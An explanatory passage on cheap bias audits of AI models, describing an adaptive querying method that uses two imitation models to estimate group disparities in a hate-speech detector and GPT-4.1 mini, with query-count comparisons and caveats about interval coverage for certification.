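Frequent audits need to be cheap, and audits with short prompts often are. About 37,000 of the responses in Young and Matthews' audit cost $14.68 in total. In such an audit, the number of cases and names limits precision more than the number of queries does. The number of queries becomes the main limit when prompts are long, when the provider limits access, or when the auditor has to check many groups every month.

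Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number of queries by choosing them adaptively. Their method measures a group disparity, not reliance. For a model that detects hate speech, it compares how reliably the model scores toxic comments above harmless ones for two groups. The method works in rounds:

1. Query the model on a small starting sample.
2. Train two small language models to imitate the answers so far, one with the largest group gap that still fits the answers and the other with the smallest.
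3. Query the real model on the texts where the two imitations disagree most.
4. Repeat until the two gaps are close together.

The table shows how many queries this method and stratified sampling each needed before their average error fell below a target. Stratified sampling draws texts at random within each group.

| Audited model | Target error | Stratified sampling | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
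| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a detector that the researchers deliberately gave a large bias, a gap of about 0.14. For the commercial model, whose gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, the saving was about fivefold at the strict target and small at the loose one. The method also retrains the imitations in every round, and the query counts don't include that computing time.

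A more serious obstacle to certification is that the interval between the two imitations' gaps can miss the true gap too often. It contained the true gap at least 95% of the time for the hate-speech detector, but less often for GPT-4.1 mini, which is built very differently from the imitations. Hartmann and colleagues warn that in such cases the interval is only a practical guide to uncertainty and does not guarantee coverage, so an equivalence test that used it would have no proven limit on false passes. Until that changes, an auditor could use the adaptive method for regular monitoring and collect a fresh random sample for the certificate.
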